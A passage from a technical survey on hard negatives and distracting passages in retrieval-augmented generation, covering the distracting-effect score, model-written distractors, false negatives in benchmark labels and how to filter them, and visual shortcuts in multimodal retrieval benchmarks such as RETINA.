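E(q, a) = E_Q(q) − λ × E_D(a)

E_Q embeds questions, E_D embeds documents, and λ sets the strength of the subtraction. With inner-product scoring, a passage's new score is its old score minus λ times its similarity to the answer. Suppose page 40 scores 0.80 against the question and 0.70 against the answer, "$412 million", while the chairman's letter scores 0.82 and 0.50. With λ = 1, page 40 drops to 0.10 and the letter to 0.32.

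They also tried subtracting only the part of the answer's vector that overlaps with the question's. With λ = 1, this makes the new query perpendicular to the answer, so a passage's similarity to the answer does not directly affect its ranking. Partial and full subtraction gave similar results. On 700 trial questions, λ = 0.5 returned almost the same passages as ordinary search. λ = 2 pushed the search too far from the topic, and the average DE fell to 0.08 with full subtraction and 0.19 with partial subtraction. They chose full subtraction with λ = 1.

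The method looks like a poor fit for Brindle. Deng and colleagues found that embedding models barely distinguish two answers that differ only in a number. Subtracting "$412 million" would therefore probably also push the 2022 page down the ranking, and that page, which gives $388 million, is the best look-alike in the collection. The method should work better when the answer is a distinctive name.

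### Having a model write the passages

Some collections contain no good look-alikes, for instance because only one document covers the topic. For these cases, Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of passage. Each prompt contained the question, the correct answer, an order to leave that answer out, and a couple of worked examples. One of the examples was the same in all four prompts: in which city are the Petronas Towers? (They are in Kuala Lumpur.)

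| Type | What the model has to write | Example for the Petronas Towers |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | True text that starts on the subject and moves to something similar | A ticket agency for the towers has its main offices in Rome |
| Hypothetical | A past or imagined situation with a different answer | Planners considered building the towers in Petaling Jaya |
| Negation | A wrong answer, marked as wrong | Petaling Jaya has many attractions, although the towers aren't there |
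| Modal statement | A wrong answer, offered as a guess | A singer in a trivia game thinks the towers are in Petaling Jaya but isn't sure |

Their main example is the question "What movie has the song on the road again?", where the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The modal passage reports that many people believe, incorrectly, that Willie Nelson's song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given the gold passage followed by this one, Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". The model answered correctly when the second passage was instead a related-topic one, about other Nelson songs in films such as *Brokeback Mountain*.

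The DE of the modal passage depended heavily on the reader model. It was 0.97 to 1.00 for the three 3B models, 0.31 to 0.44 for the three models of 7B or 8B, and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. The related-topic passage scored about 0.03 or less with every model except Falcon-3-3B, where it scored 0.34. The modal passage also explicitly states that the belief is wrong, which would make it a negation under the paper's definitions. Anyone comparing the types should check that the model wrote the type requested.

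Other researchers have used looser prompts. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) gave GPT-5 the question, the gold passage and a similar passage found by search, and asked for a new passage that kept the wording and topic but was irrelevant or contradictory. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) asked for a long, on-topic document that repeats surface details and typical pitfalls without changing the correct answer.

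Model-written passages can fail by being too close to the gold passage or too vague, and the evidence for both comes from retriever training. In *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, Sinha (2025) had four models of 4 to 30 billion parameters write negatives, then trained a small retriever on them. The retriever's nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards putting relevant passages near the top, averaged 0.292 on ten search tasks, against 0.359 with BM25 negatives. Larger models did not reliably write better negatives. Training on the 30B model's negatives gave 0.290, while training on a 14B model's gave 0.314. Many of the written passages had embeddings so close to the gold passage's that some may have been false negatives.

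*When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite fault. About 24% of the negatives that a strong model wrote from a standard prompt formed their own clusters in embedding space, away from every real document. Most of these were generic background text or off topic. The rest still had a recognisable style. A retriever trained on three model-written negatives and fifteen BM25 negatives per question did worse on three of four benchmarks than one trained on the BM25 negatives alone, apparently because it learned to spot model-written text instead of irrelevant text.

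Their remedy for the vagueness can also be used to build tests. The model lists the requirements that the gold passage meets, then writes a passage that breaks exactly one of them, using real documents from the collection as style samples. The Brindle question specifies a company, a quantity and a year, so breaking one requirement at a time gives a rival pump maker's 2023 revenue, Brindle's 2023 operating profit, and Brindle's 2022 revenue. The method cut the share of isolated passages from 24% to 3%, but it didn't remove the fingerprint. Retrievers trained only on these better passages still failed almost completely on two of the four benchmarks. A system isn't trained during a test, so it can't learn to use the fingerprint as a shortcut there. But a system trained earlier on model-written negatives might already do so, and it would then look more robust than it is.

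*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) builds misleading passages in matched pairs from two true facts that differ in one detail, such as California's minimum wage on the same date in 2015 and 2016. One passage is the true statement about the wrong year. The other is the gold passage with the wrong year's value pasted in, which makes it false. Both support the same wrong answer, so a tester can compare how well readers handle each kind. For Brindle, the pair would be the real 2022 page and a copy of page 40 altered to show $388 million. MisleadQA's 959 questions cover mix-ups of time, place and entity.

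### Which method distracts most

Amiraz and colleagues took one passage per question from each of eight methods and checked which had the highest DE. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, counting scores within 0.01 of each other as ties:

| Method | Highest DE, no tie | Highest DE, ties included |
|---|---|---|
| Search with reranking | 8.1% | 52.0% |
| Search | 4.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer-skewed search with reranking | 2.7% | 35.1% |
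| Negation | 9.3% | 27.2% |
| Modal statement | 9.1% | 24.3% |
| Answer-skewed search | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Hypothetical | 6.2% | 18.8% |
| Related topic | 3.6% | 12.4% |

Search with reranking most often produces the most distracting passage, but for about 48% of questions another method produced a more distracting one. *Beyond Relevance* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues), a short version of the paper that compares the methods only on the Natural Questions set, reports a share of about half. Ties are common, partly because many scores are near 1 and partly because search often returns the same passage with and without reranking.

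The middle column shows what each method adds beyond the others. The four written types together were the sole winners for 28% of questions, and the two answer-skewed searches for under 5%, so a tester short of time could skip answer-skewed search and lose little. The ranking of methods varied somewhat between question sets. On TriviaQA, the modal passages had a higher average DE than the reranked search results.

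DE would be of little use if it didn't predict wrong answers when the gold passage is also in the prompt. Amiraz and colleagues checked this on Natural Questions with one distractor beside the gold passage, averaging over both orders. Accuracy is in percent:

| Reader | Gold only | Gold and weak distractor | Gold and hard distractor | Hard minus weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | −7.9 |
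| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | −6.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | −4.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | −7.0 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | −8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | −6.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | −6.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B lost half a point with a weak distractor and 6.7 points with a hard one. The last column is the fairest measure of the score because both conditions add a passage and only the passage's DE differs. The gap is between 5 and 8 points for every reader, including the 70B model.

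### How far to trust the score

Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, tested the score with more passages in the prompt. Two of the researchers also worked on the original paper, so this isn't fully independent evidence. With one relevant passage and four distractors, six readers scored 5 to 9 points lower when the distractors were hard than when they were weak. In another experiment, they gave the reader five passages out of 25, always including any relevant ones. Filling the remaining places with the least distracting passages instead of the highest-ranked ones cut Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 10.6% to 4.9%, but raised correct answers only from 73.5% to 75.1%. Most of the drop in wrong answers came from extra abstention, which is close to what DE measures.

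Several hard distractors together do less harm than the sum of their individual effects. Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.2 points when four hard distractors replaced four weak ones, barely more than the 6.2 points it lost with a single hard distractor in the earlier experiment. This comparison is loose because the setups differ, but *The First Drop of Ink* found the same pattern in much longer prompts. In one of its settings, 58% of the total loss had occurred by the time hard distractors made up 10% of the filler text. Summing the DE of the retrieved passages would therefore overstate the damage from a long list.

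A passage that distracts on its own may be harmless next to the gold passage. Wang and colleagues measured how often a misleading passage pulled a reader from a correct answer to the wrong one it supported. Averaged over six open models, true passages about the wrong year, place or entity did this in 29.3% of cases when shown alone and 0.9% when shown with the gold passage. For false passages, the rates were 75.4% and 21.0%. False passages were therefore about two and a half times as harmful as true ones when shown alone, but more than twenty times as harmful beside the gold passage. Brindle's 2022 page could thus have a high DE and still do almost no damage as long as page 40 is in the prompt. DE describes a passage's effect when retrieval has failed, and is only a rough guide to its effect when retrieval has succeeded.

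The score also depends on the reader following the instruction to abstain. Falcon-3-3B often answered regardless of the passage, so nearly every passage scored as highly distracting for that model. Because the calculation checks only for NO-RESPONSE, a refusal in other words ("the document doesn't say") counts as distraction, and so does a correct answer from memory. Amiraz and colleagues reply that such habits affect all passages for the same question alike, so DE can still rank those passages against one another. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but not of their absolute cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.2, which apply across questions. The wording of the prompt also matters. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, telling readers to use only applicable context and otherwise abstain roughly halved the errors from out-of-scope passages, mainly because the readers abstained far more often.

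Readers broadly agree on which passages are distracting, with rank correlations between pairs of readers from 0.47 to 0.76. But a passage can easily be hard for one reader and harmless for another, as the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage was, so these correlations don't fully support Amiraz and colleagues' conclusion that DE belongs to the passage and depends little on the model. All seven readers date from 2024, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. Within each family, the 3B models were the easiest to distract, so the scores probably overstate the danger to current frontier models, but these data don't show by how much. DE is harder to measure on commercial models, because it requires the model's output probabilities and many services return only text. A tester can instead ask the same question 20 times and count the abstentions, which is enough to tell a DE of 0.1 from 0.9, but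 not 0.3 from 0.4.

### Choosing a method

| Purpose of the test | Passages to use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A quick first look | Top BM25 results | Misses look-alikes that use different words |
| Predicting how one system will behave in use | Top wrong results from its own retriever, after reranking if it has a reranker | Goes out of date when the embedding model changes |
| Comparing several retrievers | BM25 results pooled with the top results of every retriever in the comparison | An unpooled set is unfair to the retriever that supplied it |
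| Finding a reader's worst case | Reranked results plus negation, modal and hypothetical passages, keeping the highest DE | Overstates how often such passages turn up in practice |
| Learning which kind of error fools a reader | Passages that break one requirement, or Wang and colleagues' matched pairs | The edit may change more than one thing |
| Testing on a small collection | Model-written passages, with real documents as style samples | The style may give them away |

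The worst-case test can favor one reader when it compares two. If the tester picks the most distracting of eight passages by reader A's scores, reader A faces its worst case on every question, while reader B faces passages that may distract it less. With correlations as low as 0.47, this could easily make B look more robust when it isn't. Scoring the passages with a third model, from a different family than either reader, avoids most of this bias.

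## Checking that a hard negative really lacks the answer

All of these methods depend on knowing that a passage lacks the answer. Testers often rely on a dataset's labels, which tend to name one gold document per question, and assume that every other document lacks the answer. Brindle's 2024 report would then be a false negative, because its comparison column repeats the $412 million.

### Why the hardest negatives are the most suspect

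A page that states the same fact about the same company and year resembles the question about as closely as the gold page does, so it ranks near the top, where testers look for hard negatives. An unrelated page, such as a ferry timetable, will almost never contain Brindle's revenue. Selecting passages by distracting effect has the same problem as selecting them by rank. A false negative contains the answer, so the reader will give that answer instead of abstaining, and the passage will score close to 1. A tester who keeps the most distracting passages will therefore collect false negatives unless another check removes them first.

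In *Doc-REFRAG*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected look-alike page images to train a vision-language model on noisy search results, and found that the highest-ranked "negatives" often supported the answer. For 500 questions, they took the 20 highest-ranked images that the source datasets did not mark as relevant, and two annotators rated how well each image supported the known answer. On the five-point scale, 5 means explicit and sufficient evidence, 4 means partial or indirect evidence that strongly supports the answer, and 3 means on topic without direct evidence. The average score was 4.62 at rank 1, 4.31 at rank 2 and 3.94 at rank 3, and it stayed below 3.27 from rank 4 on.

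Hu, Xu and colleagues threw out the top three images and used those from rank 4 down. Since around three images answer each question on average, some of the images they kept may also answer it. They accept this because the training sequence always includes the right image too. This is reasonable for teaching a model to answer, but it wouldn't work for a test in which the model should abstain.

How often a document repeats a fact depends on the kind of document. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, searched the documents in MMLongBench-Doc, the source of MUDDLE's questions, for second locations of each fact. For 19.5% of a sample of 154 questions, the same fact was stated exactly somewhere outside the marked location. With an earlier sample included, the share was 54% (14 of 26) for questions about financial reports and 4% for questions about tutorial slides.

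The rate of false negatives also depends on how thoroughly the dataset's builders looked for relevant passages. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) rechecked two widely used search benchmarks and found 29,824 relevant passages that the labels had missed, more than four times the 6,976 already labelled. In *ProSearch* (2026), a benchmark for finding laboratory protocols, only 1.86% of the newly judged passages from the top ten results of 19 retrievers were relevant. In *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark that mixes text and images, a human check of the best retriever's top results for one group of tasks found 2.5% false negatives. The *ProSearch* and *MRMR* teams had already looked for extra relevant documents while labelling, which probably explains the low rates.

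Even if only 2.5% of negatives contain the answer, about 10% of questions with four negatives will have at least one false negative in the prompt, assuming the errors are independent.

### What a false negative teaches a retriever

Embedding retrievers usually learn from a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which is DPR's loss with every similarity divided by a temperature τ, a small constant that magnifies differences between scores:

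L = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) )

Wang and Liu (2020) differentiated the contrastive loss in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* to find how strongly training acts on each document. Let P be a document's softmax weight, which is its term e^(s/τ) divided by the sum of these terms over the gold document and all the negatives. Here s is the document's similarity to the question and τ is the temperature. Training pushes each negative away from the question with strength P/τ, and pulls the gold document closer with a strength equal to the sum of those pushes.

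Suppose τ is 0.05 and the question has one gold document and two negatives:

| Document | Similarity | Similarity / τ | Softmax weight P | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold document | 0.80 | 16.0 | 0.60 | Pull of 8.0 |
| Near neighbour | 0.78 | 15.6 | 0.40 | Push of 8.0 |
| Easy negative | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.0015 | Push of 0.03 |

Training pushes the near neighbour away about 270 times as hard as the easy negative. That is what it should do if the near neighbour is the 2022 page. But if it is the 2024 report, which contains the right figure, the retriever learns to rank a correct page lower and almost nothing else from this question.

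A higher temperature weakens the effect. At τ = 0.1, the ratio is about 16 instead of 270. But concentrating on near neighbours also makes the loss useful. In experiments on images, Wang and Liu found that a version of the loss that pushes equally on all negatives did much worse, while a very low temperature drove apart images with similar content.

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, a paper that later appeared as *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, tested how much correcting the labels helps. They took seven training sets with about 680,000 questions in total. GPT-4o-mini picked out the questions whose hard negatives seemed to include a relevant passage, and GPT-4o rechecked those. It confirmed at least one false negative for about 3% of the questions in SciDocsRR, 6% in HotpotQA, a third in Natural Questions and more than half in MS MARCO. (The text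 of the paper gives 56% for MS MARCO, but its counts, 326,301 out of 485,823, come to 67%.)

Thakur and colleagues then trained retrievers on the original data and on three corrected versions. They trained only E5-base, the smaller retriever, on the second version. The scores below are nDCG@10, averaged over 16 search tasks from the BEIR benchmark and five from AIR-Bench.

| Training data | E5-base, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | E5-base, AIR-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B, AIR-Bench |
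|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.508 | 0.504 | 0.368 | 0.348 |
| Affected questions deleted | 0.506 | – | 0.364 | – |
| Only the false negatives deleted | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.374 | 0.348 |
| False negatives relabelled as correct | 0.515 | 0.518 | 0.386 | 0.365 |

Relabelling gave the best average every time, with gains of 0.7 to 1.8 points (hundredths of nDCG). Deleting only the false negatives measures their harm more cleanly, because it adds no new examples. Deletion gained at most 0.6 points and in one case lost 0.2. So most of the benefit seems to come from the extra correct examples, and the false negatives do less damage than one might expect from a factor of 270. Relabelling also hurt on some tasks, such as Climate-FEVER, where E5-base fell from 0.391 to 0.367.

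### What a false negative does to a test

A false negative in a test set penalizes a system for a correct retrieval. Yuan and colleagues scored four retrievers on 46 questions whose fact also appeared on a page other than the labeled one. BM25 ranked the labeled page first for 19.6% of these questions, and ranked any page that stated the fact first for 43.5%. For ColQwen2, a retriever that works on page images, the figures were 43.5% and 56.5%. The single-page labels therefore made ColQwen2 look 24 points better than BM25 when its real lead was 13. Over all 208 questions, including those without a second page, the labels understated each retriever's score by 3 to 5 points.

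Mislabeled negatives can also lower a reader's score. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) examines the common shortcut of treating a question as unanswerable whenever the gold document is missing from the five retrieved. One of its questions asks why glucose meters don't pick up other sugars. The retriever returned a passage explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with glucose. The passage is labeled a negative, even though the gold document contains it word for word. A reader that used it to answer correctly would be marked wrong, and one that refused to answer would be marked right.

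Better retrievers make the problem worse. With the weakest of four retrievers, a model judge found the answer in 28% of the contexts that lacked the gold document. With the strongest, it found the answer in 72%. An independent check, covering three of the four retrievers, suggests that the judge was mostly right. In that check, a small reader, Qwen3-4B, answered 62–67% of these supposedly unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 1% when given no documents. With the second-strongest retriever, in 41% of the contexts wrongly labeled unanswerable, the answer came from a passage that the dataset's builders had collected as a hard negative for that question.

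In the distractors-only condition, false negatives make a good reader appear to answer without evidence. But when the gold document is also in the prompt, they give the reader a second copy of the answer, so the hard negatives look less harmful than they are.

### Five checks and what each one misses

The quickest check is to search each candidate for the answer string and drop any that contain it. This misses the same fact in another form, such as "412.0" in a table headed "$ millions". Yuan and colleagues found that the answer string did not occur on any page with the evidence for 46% of their questions, and that matching key numbers and phrases found 68% of the true supporting passages. String matching also drops passages worth keeping. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) examined passages for 20 questions where a top result contained the answer string,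 and in 30% of cases the passage gave no evidence for the answer. It also helps to compare candidates with the wording of the gold document, since Kochergin and Konovalov found near-verbatim copies of gold documents in up to 16% of the contexts that supposedly lacked them.

An entailment model can catch rewordings because it estimates whether a passage implies a statement, such as "Brindle's 2023 revenue was $412 million". It works less well when the answer depends on more than one document. If the question is how much revenue grew from 2022 to 2023, neither year's page alone may imply "$24 million". *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) found that entailment scores for single passages poorly separated useful from useless ones on three sets of multi-step questions. The AUC, which is the chance that a useful passage outscores a useless one, was 0.64, 0.52 and 0.56, where guessing gives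 0.50. Scoring both gold paragraphs together gave an AUC of 0.88. Checking passages against one step of the question at a time raised the AUC on a later step from 0.55 to 0.84.

A third option is to have a language model try to answer from the candidate alone, as MUDDLE's team did with titles and abstracts. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) required the model to copy a snippet word for word from the passage or write NO_ANSWER, which makes it harder for the model to answer from memory. The labels agreed only modestly with people's. On 500 difficult pairs, the best of three models reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o reached 0.39 in a similar check by Thakur and colleagues. Images are harder still to judge. Yuan and colleagues tested two open vision-language models on 49 cases in which a picture repeated a fact from the text or the text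 repeated one from the picture. One model missed 24 of them and the other missed 13.

This check can also miss a correct answer that differs from the expected one. Suppose Brindle's 2024 report restated 2023 revenue as $409 million after an accounting change. A tester who only compares the model's answer with "$412 million" would keep that page as a hard negative, although "$409 million" is a defensible reply. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026) handles this case by having GPT-5.5 judge whether each distractor's answer would also be acceptable. The filter removed 9% to 23% of the questions in three datasets.

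Score thresholds can filter out suspect negatives without anyone reading them. *RzenEmbed* (2025) leaves a negative out of the training loss if its similarity to the gold document exceeds a set value. Another rule drops negatives whose reranker scores are too close to the gold document's. When Choi and colleagues trained E5-base with that rule, its BEIR average was 0.511, compared with 0.508 with no cleaning and 0.521 with their own method. But high similarity doesn't show that a passage has the answer. A threshold would probably remove Brindle's 2022 page, which is nearly identical to page 40 but lacks the answer. It might keep the 2024 report, which has the answer surrounded by different text. Removing a fixed number of top-ranked passages, as *Doc-REFRAG* does, has a similar flaw, because some questions have no second copy of the answer and others have five.

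The most reliable check is for a person to read what a strong retriever returns. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisDocAgentBench*, built 120 questions, each with one correct page among 2,375 pages from 100 scientific papers, and validated them in this way:

1. The reviewer read every page of the papers that a question drew on, looking for another page that met all of its conditions.
2. An embedding model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, retrieved ten pages from the whole collection, and the reviewer inspected every one except the gold page.
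3. If another page also fitted, the reviewer added the smallest detail that would rule it out, or replaced the question.
4. The reviewer then repeated the checks on the new wording.

Step 2 can only reveal pages that the retriever finds. A stronger retriever than the one in step 2 put the right page first for 97.5% of direct questions, but for only 2.5% of questions that required two linking steps through other pages. A retriever that can't find the right page for such a question would probably miss a second right page too. Step 1 covers much of this gap, since 114 of the 120 questions rely on a single paper. When there is no known source document to read in full, a tester can pool the top results of several retrievers, as in *ProSearch*.

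How much someone has to read depends on the test. For a reader test with hand-assembled prompts, they have to check only the passages in the prompts. For a retriever test, any page in the collection could be a false negative, but only those in the top k can cause a hit to be counted as a miss. So the tester can run each retriever and, for the questions it seemed to miss, read the k pages it returned. Checking only some of the retrievers would favor them, because corrections can only raise a score.

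### When the filter removes too much

A filter that is too strict removes real hard negatives, and any system will look robust against the easy ones that remain. Model judges are prone to this error. Ban and colleagues gave a single Llama-3.3-70B judge 700 pairs of questions and passages, and it recognised only half of the irrelevant passages, so as a filter it would have removed the other half. Two copies of the same model, which started from opposite positions and argued for up to two rounds, recognised 92%. Ban and colleagues sent people the 3.5% of cases on which the two still disagreed.

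Smaller models filter more aggressively. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter judge relabelled or removed an average of 3.8 of the ten hard negatives for each question, while an 8-billion-parameter judge relabelled or removed 7.0. E5-base averaged 0.508 on BEIR when trained on the unfiltered data, 0.521 when trained on the larger judge's version, and 0.501 when trained on the smaller judge's version.

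A tester can identify a lenient judge before relying on it by giving it documents retrieved for a different conversation, which should almost never contain the answer. When Kochergin and Konovalov did this, Qwen3-14B accepted none of the 858 document sets and phi-4 accepted 4%, but the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 accepted 31%. This control provides little evidence about on-topic passages, where leniency matters most, so the tester still has to read some of the filter's decisions.

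A hand-checked sample should include passages that the filter removed as well as those it kept. In *Joint Constraint Aggregation*, a hand check of 53 cases that the GPT-5.5 filter kept found one clear error. Of 22 cases that the filter removed, only 8 were real false negatives, while 9 were good distractors and 5 were still uncertain after the checker had looked them up.

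## When an image matches the wrong document

In knowledge-based visual question answering, a system searches a collection of illustrated documents, usually Wikipedia articles, using both a photo and a question, and a vision-language model answers from the results. The question alone may give a text search almost nothing to match, as when someone photographs a building and asks when it opened without naming it. Because the search also uses the photo, a hard negative can rank high for its picture, even if its text has nothing to do with the question.

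In an example from *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a photo shows a plant of the mint family, a reverse image search on Google returns horehound, and the model answers that the plant is in "the horehound family". Horehound belongs to the mint family, so the search result was closer to the truth than the answer. On average, though, the search results helped. Adding a screenshot of them raised accuracy by 1.4 to 10.6 points in eight of nine comparisons across three models and three question sets.

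### The visual shortcut

In older benchmarks, the photo in a question shows the gold document's main subject. For example, a question about Michigan Central Station comes with a photo of the station, and the gold document is the station's article, which has its own photo of it. A retriever can take a "visual shortcut" by matching the two photos and ignoring the question's text.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, measured the shortcut with MuKA, a retriever that represents each article by its text and one picture of its main subject. On EVQA, a benchmark about species and landmarks, a version trained with only the photo kept nearly 90% of the full version's recall in the top five and top ten results. A high score on EVQA is therefore weak evidence that a retriever uses the question. The shortcut works when the answer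 is in the article about the photographed thing, but fails when the answer is elsewhere.

Retrievers can also use text as a shortcut. Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, studied searches that combine a photo with a requested change, such as a dress like this one but with shorter sleeves. They ran eleven retrievers on four benchmarks with the full query, with the text and a black image, and with the photo alone. Depending on the benchmark, 32.2% to 83.6% of queries were solvable from one input, meaning that at least one retriever put a correct image in its top ten. The share was highest on CIRR, where 53.8% of queries were solvable only from the text and 8.9% only from the photo. The strongest single retriever solved 64.4% of CIRR's queries from one input, compared with 83.6% for all eleven combined, so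 a shortcut test with one retriever will miss many cases. Chance explains little of the difference, since the combined top-ten lists for a query cover about 1% of CIRR's images.

*MCA* (2025) gives examples of a conventionally trained retriever making both mistakes. For one query, it ignored the text and returned images that resembled the photo. For another, it returned an image of a zebra facing right, which fitted the text but not the photo.

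### How RETINA breaks the link

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, RETINA, in which the photo shows something that the gold document mentions but isn't mainly about. One of their examples is the article on the Pennine Cycleway, a cycle route in England. They made each question in these steps:

1. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, lists the named things in an article that relate to its main subject, and writes a sentence about each relation. The cycleway's list includes Scammonden Reservoir, whose dam the route crosses, and Cumbria.
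2. The pipeline picks one of these things at random for the photo and another as an extra clue. The article's main subject becomes the answer.
3. The model writes a question that never names the photographed thing: which cycle route crosses the dam of "this reservoir" and also runs through Cumbria?
4. The model rewords the question, and the pipeline discards it if BM25 still finds the article in its top five. BM25 found the article for about 37% of questions before the rewording and 25% after it.

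They also removed related things whose own articles mention the main subject. If the reservoir's article mentioned the cycleway, the question would have two gold documents.

The pipeline produced 120,000 training questions. For the test set, three annotators read about 6,800 generated questions and judged 98.4% factually valid, but only 29.16% had a single correct answer and needed both the photo and the text. Of the rejected questions, 75.35% had several correct answers and 21.27% were answerable without the photo. The extra clue raised the share of unambiguous questions from 5% to 30%. The 2,000 questions that passed form the test set. Half have gold documents that also appear in the training data ("seen"), and half do not ("unseen"). Two annotators agreed on 91.3% of the 150 questions they both checked, so a few ambiguous questions probably remain.

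### What the retrievers found

These are Recall@5 figures, in percent, for retrievers trained on EVQA and RETINA together. InfoSeek is another older benchmark in which the shortcut works.

| Retriever | Indexed for each article | InfoSeek | EVQA | RETINA, seen | RETINA, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreFLMR | Text | 40.7 | 63.9 | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| MuKA | Text and one picture | 51.7 | 64.9 | 20.8 | 8.6 |
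| MIMIR | Text and several pictures | 53.3 | 65.8 | 43.2 | 36.9 |

Using document images helps MuKA on the older benchmarks but hurts it slightly on RETINA. The comparison is with PreFLMR, which uses only text for documents but still includes the photo in its queries. MuKA trails PreFLMR on RETINA by only two or three points, on 1,000 questions per split. But it also trailed on both splits when Lee and colleagues trained the two models on InfoSeek, EVQA or RETINA alone.

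MIMIR is Lee and colleagues' own retriever. It extends MuKA by indexing, with each article, pictures of the related things that the article mentions, 4.3 of them on average. The effect is easiest to see in the scoring. All three retrievers use multi-vector scoring, which adds up the best match for each query vector. Suppose the photo and the question's text contribute 30 vectors each, with these invented average matches:

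| Article | Photo vectors | Text vectors | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scammonden Reservoir | 0.9 | 0.5 | 42 |
| Pennine Cycleway, with a picture of the route | 0.5 | 0.8 | 39 |
| Pennine Cycleway, with a picture of the reservoir added | 0.9 | 0.8 | 51 |

With one picture per article, the reservoir's own article ranks first although it doesn't contain the answer. Once the cycleway's article also has a picture of the reservoir, the photo no longer separates the two articles, and their ranking depends on the text.

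Lee and colleagues tested this by counting how often each retriever returned look-alikes. They defined these as the articles about the photographed thing itself, which lack the answer. MuKA ranked a look-alike first more often than the gold document, and the problem was worse on unseen documents. MIMIR ranked the gold document higher throughout.

When trained only on RETINA, MuKA retrieved a look-alike and left the gold document outside the top five for 11.3% of all questions. These are a minority of its failures, since the gold document was missing from the top five for 78% of seen questions and 90% of unseen ones. The 11.3% excludes articles about other things that merely look similar, such as pages with trees or snowy landscapes, which MuKA also retrieved. Even so, many of the misses probably occurred because neither the gold article's picture nor its wording matches the query well.

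Removing the text also lowered recall on RETINA, by nearly half, compared with about a tenth on EVQA. The two drops are hard to compare because the tests used different retrievers, MIMIR on RETINA and MuKA on EVQA. The photo-only version of MIMIR still kept about half its recall, probably because few articles in the collection have a picture of any given reservoir.

### Is it just a bigger index?

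MIMIR stores 2.3 times as many vectors per article as a single-picture retriever, and more vectors mean more chances of a good match. Lee and colleagues therefore enlarged the other retrievers' indexes to the same size in several ways:

| Retriever | Addition to each article | Recall@5, seen | Recall@5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuKA | Extra vectors | 21.2 | 8.9 |
| MuKA | Crops and flips of the main picture | 17.2 | 6.3 |
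| PreFLMR | Extra vectors | 24.2 | 12.4 |
| PreFLMR | Text passages about the related things | 27.2 | 14.7 |
| MIMIR | Pictures of the related things | 43.2 | 36.9 |

None of the additions comes close to MIMIR. Crops and flips made MuKA worse, presumably because they gave the main picture more weight. The text passages helped a little on RETINA but cut PreFLMR's recall on EVQA from 63.9 to 43.1, because they made many wrong articles look relevant. The gain does come from what the pictures show, since recall fell when Lee and colleagues kept the number of pictures constant but replaced some with pictures of unrelated things. Recall on seen documents went from 43.2 to 42.8 with 10% replaced, 40.9 with 20% and 36.8 with 30%.

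MIMIR also has a more awkward advantage that the controls don't address. Qwen2.5-32B selected both the related things used to make RETINA's questions and the related things whose pictures MIMIR indexes. MIMIR's index should therefore contain a picture of the thing photographed in nearly every test question. Lee and colleagues say that Wikipedia's hyperlinks could replace the model's list, which is plausible, but they report no results with hyperlinks. A list from another source would miss some of the photographed things, and MIMIR's recall depends on coverage. With only one related picture per article, its recall on seen documents was at most 24.7.

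Better retrieval also improved the answers. VILA-13B, the reader, answered 31.6% of unseen questions correctly from MIMIR's top five articles, 12.2% from MuKA's, and 70.2% from the gold document. GPT-4o answered 37.5% correctly from memory, without any documents, which was more than VILA-13B managed with MIMIR's articles. With those articles, GPT-4o reached 57.2%.

### Look-alike images in the reader's prompt

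RETINA mainly tests retrievers. Ji (2025), in *MRAG-Suite*, tested readers, using eight question sets that cover photos, charts, slides and scanned pages. Six vision-language models answered with only the gold evidence, with the gold evidence mixed with distractors, and with only the distractors. Ji chose distractors that score as similar under CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in one space. These are the scores averaged over the six models, in percent:

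| Question set | Gold only | Gold and distractors | Distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRAG-Bench (photos of animals and objects) | 27.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| Visual-RAG (fine-grained photos) | 22.4 | 23.2 | 15.5 |
| WebQA (web images and captions) | 12.7 | 16.0 | 17.1 |
| Chart-MRAG (charts) | 17.7 | 18.7 | 15.9 |
| VisRAG-Plot (technical plots) | 32.6 | 26.4 | 6.5 |
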